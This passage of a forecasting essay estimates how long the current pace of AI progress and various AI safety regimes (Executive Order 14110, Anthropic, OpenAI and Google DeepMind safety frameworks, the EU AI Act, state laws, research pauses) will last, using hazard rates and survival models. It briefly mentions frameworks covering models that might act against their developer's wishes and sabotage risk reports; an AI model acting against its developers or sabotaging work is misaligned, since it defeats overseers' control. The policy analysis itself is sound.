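| Cause | Hazard of slowing | Hazard of speeding up |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning fills the computing budget | High in 2026 and 2027, then falling | None |
| Limits on chips and money | Low now, rising steeply towards 2030 | None |
| Limits on power and text | Rising slowly, dates very uncertain | None |
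| AI does more of the research | Little direct effect | Rising through 2027, lower later if chips become the bottleneck |
| A coordinated pause | Rises with incidents and alarm | Rises when the pause is about to end |

The table omits large new base models because they may cause jumps rather than lasting changes of pace. Wiblin expects each company to train one every year or two. In July 2026 he thought, based on two data points, that Anthropic had returned to its earlier rate after the Mythos jump. METR's later finding is evidence against this.

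To see what the table implies for durations, suppose the following hazards, expressed as chances per year. The figures are rough judgements. They give the feedback loop a substantial chance in the next two years, give the slowdown somewhat less weight because it did not appear in 2026, and put most of the resource risk near 2030.

| Year | Slowing | Speeding up | Chance that the present pace lasts to the end of the year |
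|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 64% |
| 2028 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 41% |
| 2029 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 2030 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 12% |

The last column is e^(−total), where the total is the sum of the two hazards over the years so far. The median end of the present pace is about 18 months away, in the middle of 2028. By the end of 2030, there is a 49% chance that the pace has ended in a speed-up, a 40% chance that it has ended in a slowdown and a 12% chance that it is still going.

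The slowing column alone answers the question of when progress will slow, regardless of whether it speeds up first. If an earlier speed-up leaves the hazards in that column unchanged, the median time to a slowdown is about 38 months, which falls in early 2030. The answers to the two questions differ by a factor of two, and the 60-month record cannot separate them because it contains no slowdown.

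The forecast is sensitive to the feedback loop. Halving the hazard of a speed-up lengthens the median from 18 months to 27, and doubling it shortens the median to 11 months. A forecaster would therefore gain more from settling the disagreement between Davidson, Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project than from dating the last breakpoint precisely.

### What elapsed time adds

For the next year, forecasts based on the spurt's causes and those based only on its age are similar. The 64% chance calculated from the hazards falls within the 54% to 83% range of the age-only forecasts. The two kinds of forecast diverge as the spurt gets older.

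| Months remaining (median), if the pace has not changed by December of | Same again, from April 2024 | Common rate, two breaks | Calendar hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 25 | 18 |
| 2027 | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| 2028 | 56 | 35 | 15 |
| 2029 | 68 | 40 | 11 |

By December 2029, the "same again" forecast is six times as long as the forecast based on causes, because the "same again" forecast gets longer as the chip limit gets closer. The limit would be equally close if the spurt had begun a year earlier or later.

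A forecaster who is unsure of the hazards can still learn something from the spurt's age. Suppose the hazards above and hazards half as large seem equally likely. If the pace then lasts through 2027, the chance that the lower hazards are right rises from 50% to 56%. But 2030 is also a year closer by then, which more than offsets this evidence, so the median remaining duration falls from 25.5 months to 24.8.

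Even that small update may come too late to use. A break in the trend takes so long to confirm that nobody may know in December 2027 whether the present pace has already ended. Companies will know sooner how much of their computing budget goes to reinforcement learning, how many chips they have on order and whether extra AI labour still speeds up their experiments. Publishing this information would improve outsiders' forecasts far more than learning that the spurt had lasted another year.

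## How long have AI safety regimes lasted?

The start of a safety regime is easier to date than the start of a capability spurt, because a regime usually begins on the day somebody signs or publishes a document. The end is harder to date. A president can revoke an order outright, but legislatures and companies more often postpone part of a law or policy, rewrite it or stop mentioning it.

The table lists 13 regimes under their own names and counts their lengths to 5 December 2026.

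| Regime | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July 2023 | None declared | 1,233 so far |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Running | 1,173 so far |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | 20 January 2025, revoked | 448 |
| US AI Safety Institute | 1 November 2023 | 3 June 2025, renamed | 580 |
| UK AI Safety Institute | 2 November 2023 | 14 February 2025, renamed | 470 |
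| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Running | 1,083 so far |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Running | 932 so far |
| Seoul commitments | 21 May 2024 | None declared | 928 so far |
| EU AI Act | 1 August 2024 | Running | 856 so far |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | Running | 432 so far |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Running | About 350 so far |
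| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Running | 67 so far |
| Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models | 30 November 2026 | Running | 5 so far |

Only the executive order has clearly ended. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, according to a US Code note reproduced by CustomsMobile, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in Georgetown University's AGORA database of AI policies, lists the order as defunct. Even this ending was incomplete, because Trump left agencies to review what they had already done under the order.

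The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up to help carry out the order, kept its name for another 134 days, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its British counterpart had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when ministers said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Both institutes should count as still running in a forecast of whether governments will keep testing AI models, but they might count as ended if the question is whether safety in the broad sense is still their official purpose.

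How long the voluntary commitments of July 2023 lasted depends on whether and when they ended. Seven companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders test their models, and said the promises would hold until regulation on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such regulation, so by their own terms the commitments are still in force after 1,233 days. If they instead ended with the administration that arranged them, they lasted 549 days.

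A last option is to count the July 2023 commitments as lasting 1,166 days, until the accord of September 2026 replaced them. Four of the accord's six signatories had also signed in 2023. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the pact is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Because the text contains so little that can be enforced, it will be hard to tell when companies have stopped following it.

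### One law with several ages

The EU AI Act came into force on a single date, but its provisions apply in stages, so its age depends on which provisions a forecaster is studying.

| Part of the Act | Began to apply | Days so far |
|---|---|---|
| The Act as a whole | 1 August 2024 (in force) | 856 |
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | 671 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 490 |
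| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 125 |
| Duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | 0 |

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now inspect the largest AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Most of the high-risk duties, which cover AI in areas such as hiring and credit, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them and came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties never began, so they have not ended, but a company that spent two years preparing for them may see little difference between a postponed rule and one that ended. A table with only start and end dates cannot show that a rule was postponed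 before it began.

The American state laws have the same problem on a smaller scale. California's SB 53 is 432 days old counting from the governor's signature and 338 days old counting from 1 January 2026, when its duties began. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027. If Congress overrode state AI laws this month, the New York law would have lasted about a year counting from the signature, and no time at all counting from the start of its duties.

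Congress has not done so yet. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), based on a copy from July, classes the White House's plan to override state laws as a proposal. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published in October, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed a leaked draft bill by Anthropic and doubted that it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Such a bill would create federal safety duties and cancel some of California's. A researcher would have to compare the two laws duty by duty to tell whether the Californian regime had ended or become federal.

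### Anthropic's policy by version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has the longest detailed record. Anthropic's page of current and past versions (Anthropic, 2026) gives the date each version took effect, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the most recent date.

| Version | Took effect | Days | Main change |
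|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 392 | First policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 167 | More flexible testing, new threshold for AI research ability |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 44 | Research threshold split in two, new weapons threshold |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 286 | Security standard covers fewer insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 37 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 27 | Research threshold clarified |
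| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | More power for the company's oversight trust |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 43 | Weapons threshold revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 150 so far | Research threshold revised, fewer staff see full risk reports |

The eight versions that have ended lasted 128 days on average, with a median of about 44. But several of them differ from the next version by little more than a clarification. For example, Anthropic issued version 3.1 after readers pointed out that "doubling the rate of progress" could refer to either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity.

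The February 2026 rewrite was different from earlier ones. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had already undertaken in version 1.0 to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level.

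Since February, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic gave up the promise in anticipation of this situation, which it concedes "has not yet arisen".

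It is debatable whether the promise was ever as firm as it sounded. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, writes that the company could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this view, the company used an option that the policy had included from the start. That affects how much blame Anthropic deserves, but hardly changes when the promise ended. The policy's commitment to stop regardless of what rivals were doing lasted until 24 February 2026.

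### Anthropic's policy by provision

Measuring each provision separately gives another set of durations for the same policy. The table counts a provision as ended when Anthropic deleted or narrowed it.

| Provision | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training or deployment without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | 19 September 2023 | 24 February 2026, made conditional on rivals | 889 |
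| Full testing at least every three months | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024, relaxed to six | 392 |
| Tests with a sixfold safety margin | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024, now informal estimates | 392 |
| Basic security standard covers copying of a model through its answers | 19 September 2023 | 15 October 2024, dropped | 392 |
| Tests for the next safety level ready before models reach the present one | 19 September 2023 | 31 March 2025, recorded as dropped | 559 |
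| Higher security standard covers most sophisticated insiders | 15 October 2024 | 14 May 2025, narrowed | 211 |
| Unredacted risk reports for all staff with normal clearance | 24 February 2026 | 8 July 2026, now at least 200 staff | 134 |
| A named officer responsible for the policy | 19 September 2023 | Running | 1,173 so far |
| A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | 15 October 2024 | Running, redefined several times | 781 so far |
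| Public risk reports every three to six months | 24 February 2026 | Running | 284 so far |

Seven of these ten provisions have ended, although the policy itself has not. The share would be lower in a longer list, because most of the text is routine and survived from one version to the next. The table also covers only what Anthropic wrote, and the company failed to meet some provisions before it changed them. In October 2024 it admitted that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that one set of tests had not been designed for the sixfold margin. The new version of the policy then relaxed both requirements.

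The May 2025 narrowing came eight days before Anthropic first applied the higher security standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Like the six-day gap for the EU's high-risk duties, this suggests that a rule is especially likely to be weakened just before it first applies. That date may matter more than the rule's age.

The choice of definition changes the number of endings from zero to eight.

| What counts as an end | Endings | Days each lasted | Endings per month |
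|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws the policy | 0 | 1,173 so far | 0% |
| The central promise goes | 1 | 889 | 3.4% |
| A new whole-number version | 2 | 392, 497 and 284 so far | 5.2% |
| Any new version | 8 | 27 to 392, and 150 so far | 21% |

Assuming a constant hazard, the last three rows imply median lifetimes of about 20, 13 and 3 months, respectively. All of these figures come from one company's policy over a little more than three years, and none of the dates are disputed.

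The difference between the policy's name and its provisions began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic based this determination on what it expected from future models. In a document dated the day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain."

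Under the old promise, a company that reached a threshold without the required safeguards had to stop. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to delay its work in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, but cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. In the second, every competitor at that level can make such a case and Anthropic's protections fall short of theirs. Otherwise, passing the threshold mainly brings more scrutiny. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version, at least one outside organisation must review the full report. METR reviewed part of the August report in this way and agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low.

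Anthropic still stopped the general release of new advanced models twenty days after the filing so that its safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its unconditional promise to hold back models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's latest steps as voluntary and hopes to formalize them over time. A record of texts would show a regime that had weakened in February and a new one, five days old, that the company has not yet written into its policy.

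### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies have changed their frameworks less often.

| Framework | Took effect | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta version | 18 December 2023 | 484 |
| OpenAI, version 2 | 15 April 2025 | 599 so far |
| Google DeepMind, 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | 263 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | 230 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | 207 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | 232 so far |

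OpenAI (2023) described its first framework for tracking catastrophic risks as a "living document", and rewrote it once. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas and drops persuasion, which the beta version had tracked for 484 days. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, and pointed out that the old critical level had described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their own interests. Google DeepMind, by contrast, announced more risk domains in September 2025, including harmful manipulation (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025).

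OpenAI also made its requirements depend on its rivals, ten months before Anthropic did. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* highlights a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. If adding such a clause counts as ending an unconditional promise, OpenAI's promise lasted 484 days and Anthropic's lasted 889. If only an actual adjustment counts, OpenAI's may still be in force.

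The rewrite also strengthened parts of the framework, so the label "weakened" would be incomplete. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the new version as stricter about what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The outside comparison *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the new text reflects clearer thinking and covers models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use. But it also says the sections on safeguards omit how sure the company must be that they work, so the framework is not much of a commitment.

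OpenAI was still using the Preparedness Framework in 2026. In a separate document published in May to meet the Californian and European rules, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattacks.

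The dates for Google DeepMind's versions come from the company's own list in *Frontier Safety*. At Seoul, companies had agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Google DeepMind published version 2.0 six days before that summit and referred to the Seoul commitments in its announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025). The latest version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), mostly adds to the previous one. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes a higher security standard against insiders and well-funded criminals, but calls the new governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement.

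At Seoul, 16 companies, including these three, also agreed that in the extreme they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. None of the three has publicly withdrawn from that agreement. It is doubtful that Anthropic's current policy is compatible with it, but under the Seoul text each company sets its own thresholds, so there may never be a date on which anyone could say the commitment had been broken.

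### Endings recorded too early, and too late

Political scientists have met this problem in records of civil wars and terrorist groups. Bagozzi, Joo and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Split Population Survival Model for Duration Data*, point out that researchers often count a civil war as over after two years with fewer than 25 battle deaths in each. A small war in a remote area can continue at that level indefinitely, in which case the rule records an ending that did not happen. Researchers likewise date the end of a terrorist group by its last known attack.

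A false ending should be treated as a censored episode, because counting it as a real ending makes durations look too short. If regimes end at a rate h and the person compiling the record adds false endings at a rate m, the recorded hazard rate is h + m. Suppose the true rate for Anthropic's policy is 3.4% a month, the rate at which it lost its central promise. Counting every new version as an ending raises the recorded rate to 21% a month, and more than four fifths of that comes from revisions that either left the promise unchanged or came after it was gone.

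Bagozzi and colleagues stress that the bias is worse when false endings are correlated with what a researcher wants to study. Counting every new version as an ending makes Anthropic's policy look much less stable than OpenAI's, with eight endings against one in about the same time. Part of that difference comes from Anthropic's more careful record-keeping, since it numbers and explains even small edits. Counting versions also distorts the effect of a document's age. Anthropic issued four revisions in the five months after its rewrite, mostly to fix the new text. If those count as endings, young documents will seem more likely to end than old ones, whether or not their promises change.

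Bagozzi and colleagues try to correct the bias with a model in which a recorded ending has a probability α of being false. Each recorded ending contributes α + (1 − α)f(t) to the likelihood, where f(t) is the density of true endings at time t. This formula is flawed because it adds a probability to a rate per unit of time, so the estimates change if durations are measured in months instead of years. With so few regimes, it would be better to read the documents and judge whether each ending is real even if the formula were sound.

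Ready-made databases can mislead about which regimes have ended. AGORA lists *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* as defunct and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* as enacted. Someone relying on these entries would count one regime that has ended and one that is still running, but Google DeepMind has since replaced both versions, and the framework they belonged to continues.

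The opposite error is to record a regime as still running after it has ended in practice. Bagozzi and colleagues mention such cases only in a footnote and leave them to further research. This error may be the more serious one for AI safety. A company has good reason to keep the name of a policy that regulators, customers and staff recognise, and nobody has to announce that a voluntary promise no longer has any effect. The commitments of July 2023 could have had no effect for almost two years without anything in the public record showing it.

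### Regimes that left little trace

A list made in December 2026 also depends on what is still easy to find. Suppose Anthropic had published no changelog, and someone had saved a copy of its policy every 1 January and 1 July from 2024 on. The six copies would include only versions 1.0, 2.0, 2.2 and 3.3. Those four lasted 222 days on average, compared with 128 for all eight versions that have ended, because the four missing versions each lasted less than 45 days. Missing short-lived versions makes regimes look more durable while counting false endings makes them look less durable, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

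Short-lived commitments are especially easy to miss if they were never part of a named policy. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, regular risk reports covering all its released models began to serve much the same purpose. By then, the promise had stood on its own for about three months. It appears in the company's notes on the policy but not in the list of versions.

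The list above covers three companies, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind. The three are among the most closely watched, so if one of the other nine had dropped a promise after a few weeks, people would have been less likely to comment on it. Later endings should be easier to date while SB 53 remains in force, because it requires large developers to publish any material change to their safety framework, and their reasons for it, within 30 days.

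## Does an AI safety regime become less likely to end as it ages?

Only one of the 13 AI safety regimes has clearly ended, which is too few to tell whether regimes become less likely to end as they age. Political scientists have larger datasets, covering hundreds of government agencies, thousands of presidential orders, and systems of government. None of these closely resembles an AI law or a company policy, but some of the same pressures affect them all.

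Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, trace the idea that age protects an institution to Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi, who thought that an agency's chance of termination is highest at the start and falls after that. A new agency hires staff, secures a budget and finds allies among legislators and the groups it serves, and these ties strengthen with time.

An AI law might gain protection in the same way. Once a developer has set up the testing and reporting that a law requires, repeal saves it only the running costs, and the auditors it hires have a reason to defend the law. *Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential orders, similarly argues that a president who acts alone for a weakly organised group can start a feedback loop that reduces opposition, so an order that is easy to revoke on paper may still last. Weak rules also tend to end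 early, so the surviving rules look stronger even if none of them has changed.

However, many threats to a regime have little to do with its age. A new president can revoke an executive order with a signature, whether the order is one year old or ten. Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise after 889 days because it expected rivals to keep going, and it would have had the same reason after 300 days. A new capability can make a test useless, however old the test is. Age might even weaken a rule, because the coalition behind it is strongest on the day it passes and loses members at each election.

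### US government agencies

Carpenter and Lewis studied 398 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory commissions and agencies meant to be temporary. The government had terminated 227 of them, or 57%, by the end of 1997. The study counted a renamed agency as terminated only if its functions, staff and organisation also changed. By that standard, the US AI Safety Institute may not have ended when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

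Their theory is that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare events, such as scandals and disasters. Closing an agency is costly and nearly impossible to undo, so they wait for enough evidence. A new agency has had no time to fail, so its hazard of being closed starts near zero. The hazard rises as failures come to light and politicians close the bad agencies. In this theory, it then falls because the agencies that remain are mostly those that seldom fail, not because age has made them stronger.

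To test this, Carpenter and Lewis fitted several curves, including the log-logistic

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/m)^(1/γ)),

where m is the median lifetime. If γ is 1 or more, the hazard falls from the start, as Downs expected. If γ is below 1, the hazard rises first. The estimate was 0.74, with a standard error of 0.05, which favours an early rise.

The evidence for the rise in the hazard is weaker in a model that estimates the hazard separately for each year of age. In that model, the first-year hazard is about half the fifth-year hazard, but a difference that large would occur about one time in ten if the two were equal. The age at which the hazard peaks is also uncertain. It is five years in the study's abstract and twelve in its conclusion.

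The exact peak hardly matters for forecasting. The 227 endings occurred over about 6,300 agency-years, a rate of 3.6% a year. If the hazard were constant, the median lifetime would be about 19 years. Using 19 years for m and 0.74 for γ shows roughly how the forecast changes with age.

| Age of agency (years) | Median remaining (years) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 19 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 24 |
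| 40 | 36 |

After its first decade or so, an agency becomes less likely to end as it ages (a Lindy effect), but before that its age makes almost no difference to its chance of ending. Every AI safety regime on the list is less than three and a half years old.

Politics made much more difference. An agency's hazard was about 60% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its creation. For agencies created when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, the hazard was about three and a half times as high if the other party now controlled both as it was if the first party still did. Agencies created by statute had about a third of the hazard of those created by executive order. A forecast of how long an AI safety body will last should therefore consider who created it, and how, before considering its age.

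### Executive orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, asked why some presidential orders outlast others. Her data cover orders issued between 1937 and 2013, with one record per order per year. She used Cox models, which estimate how much a condition multiplies the hazard without specifying how the hazard changes with age. Her study therefore tests the influence of politics, not the Lindy effect.

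Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis in *Executive Action that Lasts* and found errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. The results were broadly similar after these errors were corrected, but adding or removing control variables changed several effects from positive to negative. The most robust finding was about political disagreement between the president who issued an order and the one in office.

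Their data also show how a single date can account for many of the endings in a record of durations. In 1986, President Reagan signed one order that revoked more than 360 others, about 23% of all the revocations in Thrower's data. According to Lowande and Poznansky, most of the revoked orders had long since served their purpose. A plot of the hazard by age would show extra endings at the ages those orders had reached in 1986, even though their ages did not cause the revocations.

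About three quarters of the orders were still formally in force, but that doesn't show that a typical order is durable. An order to transfer land has achieved its purpose once the transfer is complete, so a later president gains little by revoking it. An order that requires companies to keep reporting to the government has effects only while it is in force, so an opponent gains much more by ending it.

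Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* found that the average yearly rate of reversals was only slightly higher after a change of party (7.8%) than when the same party kept the White House (7.1%). The gap is probably small because most orders are routine, so the average is a poor guide to the fate of an order that a candidate has campaigned against.

### Systems of government

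Political scientists also use "regime" to mean a system of government. In *Dynamics of Political Systems*, Buchheim and Ulbricht (2015) combined records from 175 countries between 1919 and 2004, covering 251 successful revolts and 97 reforms that made a country more democratic. Both were less frequent in older regimes.

In their model, what observers learn about a hazard can itself lower it. Opponents don't know how vulnerable a government is, and each quiet year persuades them that it is strong, so fewer of them are willing to risk a revolt. An AI law could become less likely to be repealed in a similar way. If lobbyists fail to repeal it three times, they may spend their money elsewhere, even if support for the law in the legislature hasn't grown.

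The data only partly support this for revolts. Buchheim and Ulbricht also compared each country with itself over time and allowed for years of worldwide unrest. In that comparison, being 25 years older lowered a regime's yearly chance of reform by about half a percentage point, compared with an average chance of roughly 1.1%. The yearly chance of revolt, about 2.8% on average, fell by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, with a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4. Much of the raw decline in revolts may therefore come from mixing countries that are always prone to coups with countries that are not. But Buchheim and Ulbricht point out that most countries have had few regimes, so the test may be too weak to detect an effect.

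### Pauses in research and testing

Past pauses in research and weapons testing are closer to what Anthropic has done than the life of an agency is.

| Pause | Announced length | Actual length | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, from July 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the risks | 216 days | A conference replaced it with safety rules |
| Research on making bird flu more transmissible, from January 2012 | 60 days | 369 days | Researchers judged that some countries had adequate rules |
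| US funding for some gain-of-function research, from October 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | 1,159 days | Case-by-case review replaced it |
| US, British and Soviet nuclear tests, from November 1958 | One year at first | 1,033 days | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| Soviet nuclear tests, from August 1985 | About five months | 569 days | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US nuclear tests, from October 1992 | Nine months | 33 years by October 2025 | Still in force at that date |

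(Gain-of-function research gives a virus or other organism new abilities. The funding pause covered work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.)

The three biological pauses ended when someone had worked out what should replace them. The scientists who called for the 1974 pause also asked for an international meeting early the following year, and that meeting ended the pause. The Soviet nuclear-testing pause of 1985 ended after the United States had declined to join it, and the Soviet government had said in advance that it would test again after the first American test of 1987. In both cases, the announcements were a better guide to when the pause would end than its age was.

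All four pauses with an announced length lasted longer than planned, which suggests that a stated length is often a minimum. But people remember the pauses that became important, so a table of pauses would probably omit a laboratory that stopped for a month and restarted on schedule.

The US nuclear testing pause also shows how one case can create a heavy tail. The five pauses that ended lasted 669 days on average. If the hazard were constant at that rate, the chance of a pause lasting 33 years would be about one in 70 million. The US pause had unusual support because the country had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons without more. In October 2025, President Trump said he had ordered testing to resume, and the pause's 33-year length would have been a poor reason to dismiss his statement.

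### Two forecasts that fail

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. On 1 January, when the order was 429 days old, Gott's "same again" rule would have given it a median remaining life of another 429 days, until March 2026, and a 4% chance (19/(429 + 19)) of ending by 20 January.

Events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, so one miss doesn't refute the rule. The problem is that people could foresee this ending, because Trump had promised during the campaign to repeal the order. Thrower, in *Trump's executive orders can make change*, describes Trump's plan for about 100 orders, many meant to undo President Biden's legacy.

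The rule's forecast also moved in the wrong direction. The order would be 448 days old on inauguration day, so under the rule, the chance that it would end by then was the number of days left divided by 448. That was 17% on election day, 4% on 1 January and 0.2% on 19 January. Someone who gave Trump an even chance of winning, and a 90% chance of keeping his promise at once if he won, would have forecast 45% before the election and 90% after it.

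The larger records would not have made the forecast accurate by themselves. Even at ten times the average agency's hazard, or 36% a year, the chance of an ending within those 19 days is about 2%. The average covers hundreds of agencies, and a president had scheduled very few of them for abolition on his first day.

"Same again" fails in the opposite way for Anthropic's delay in training its next model. The company announced the delay on 30 November 2026, so on 6 December it is six days old. "Same again" gives the delay a median of six more days and only a one-in-seven chance of lasting until 11 January, six weeks after the announcement. But the company has said the delay will last at least six weeks.

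The start date is uncertain too. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay runs "from November to January", so it may have begun before the announcement. If it began on 1 November, it is 35 days old on 6 December, and "same again" gives a 49% chance that it lasts until 11 January, more than three times the chance if it began a month later.

The terms of the delay are more useful than either calculation. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress is unsatisfactory by January. The delay is meant to improve alignment and protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to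 projects such as alignment. A sensible forecast gives the delay a very low hazard until January and a high one after that, with some chance of an extension.

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and have other work to do before the next. If so, the delay sets the company back less than it appears to and is even less likely to end early.

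The delay's length is also a poor measure of its effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. The delay stops one training run while other research continues.

Anthropic announced a second restraint at the same time. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026) quotes these terms in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and calls the restraint wholly inadequate. On day 13 of a 14-day period, the "same again" rule predicts 13 more days, but only one remains under the terms. The practice itself is an experiment with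 no stated end, so how long Anthropic will keep it up is a separate forecast. According to Lifland, continuing it while AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, far more than the six-week training delay would.

### Adding known dates to a base rate

A better forecast starts with a hazard from comparable cases and adds the dates on which an ending is especially likely. If h is the base hazard and p₁, p₂ and so on are the extra chances of an ending at each date before time r, then

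S(r) = e^(−hr) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

The EU's postponed duties for high-risk AI systems are a good example because their main dates are public. Here, the duties count as ended if lawmakers postpone them again or remove a large part of them. The base hazard below is 3.6% a year, the figure from US agencies. The extra chances are rough judgements. The largest is at the first deadline because the EU has already postponed these duties once, only days before they were due to apply.

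| Date | Event | Extra chance of an ending | Chance that the duties survive past this date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The first duties begin | 25% | 72% |
| 2 August 2028 | The remaining duties begin | 15% | 60% |
| August 2029 | General review, required by the Act as passed | 10% | 52% |

The base hazard alone gives the duties a 90% chance of lasting three years, while the full forecast gives about 50%. Doubling the base hazard lowers the full forecast to 46%, and halving the extra chances of ending raises it to 69%. The base hazard is probably too low, since amending a duty is much easier than closing an agency, but the deadlines still deserve most of the forecaster's attention.

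"Same again" gives a 44% chance of surviving three years if the age is counted from the day the Act came into force, and 11% if it is counted from the postponement. The first figure happens to be close to the full forecast. But "same again" spreads the risk smoothly and doesn't treat December 2027 differently from any other date, so it is little use to a company deciding when to prepare.

If a body rests on a US president's authority, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does, a forecaster should add an extra chance that it ends after the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. The size of that chance should depend on who is likely to win the election and what the candidates have said about the body. California's SB 53 is harder to forecast because Congress could override it in any session. The extra risk comes from particular bills and votes, so a forecaster has to update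 it as they appear.

### When the pace of AI changes the rules

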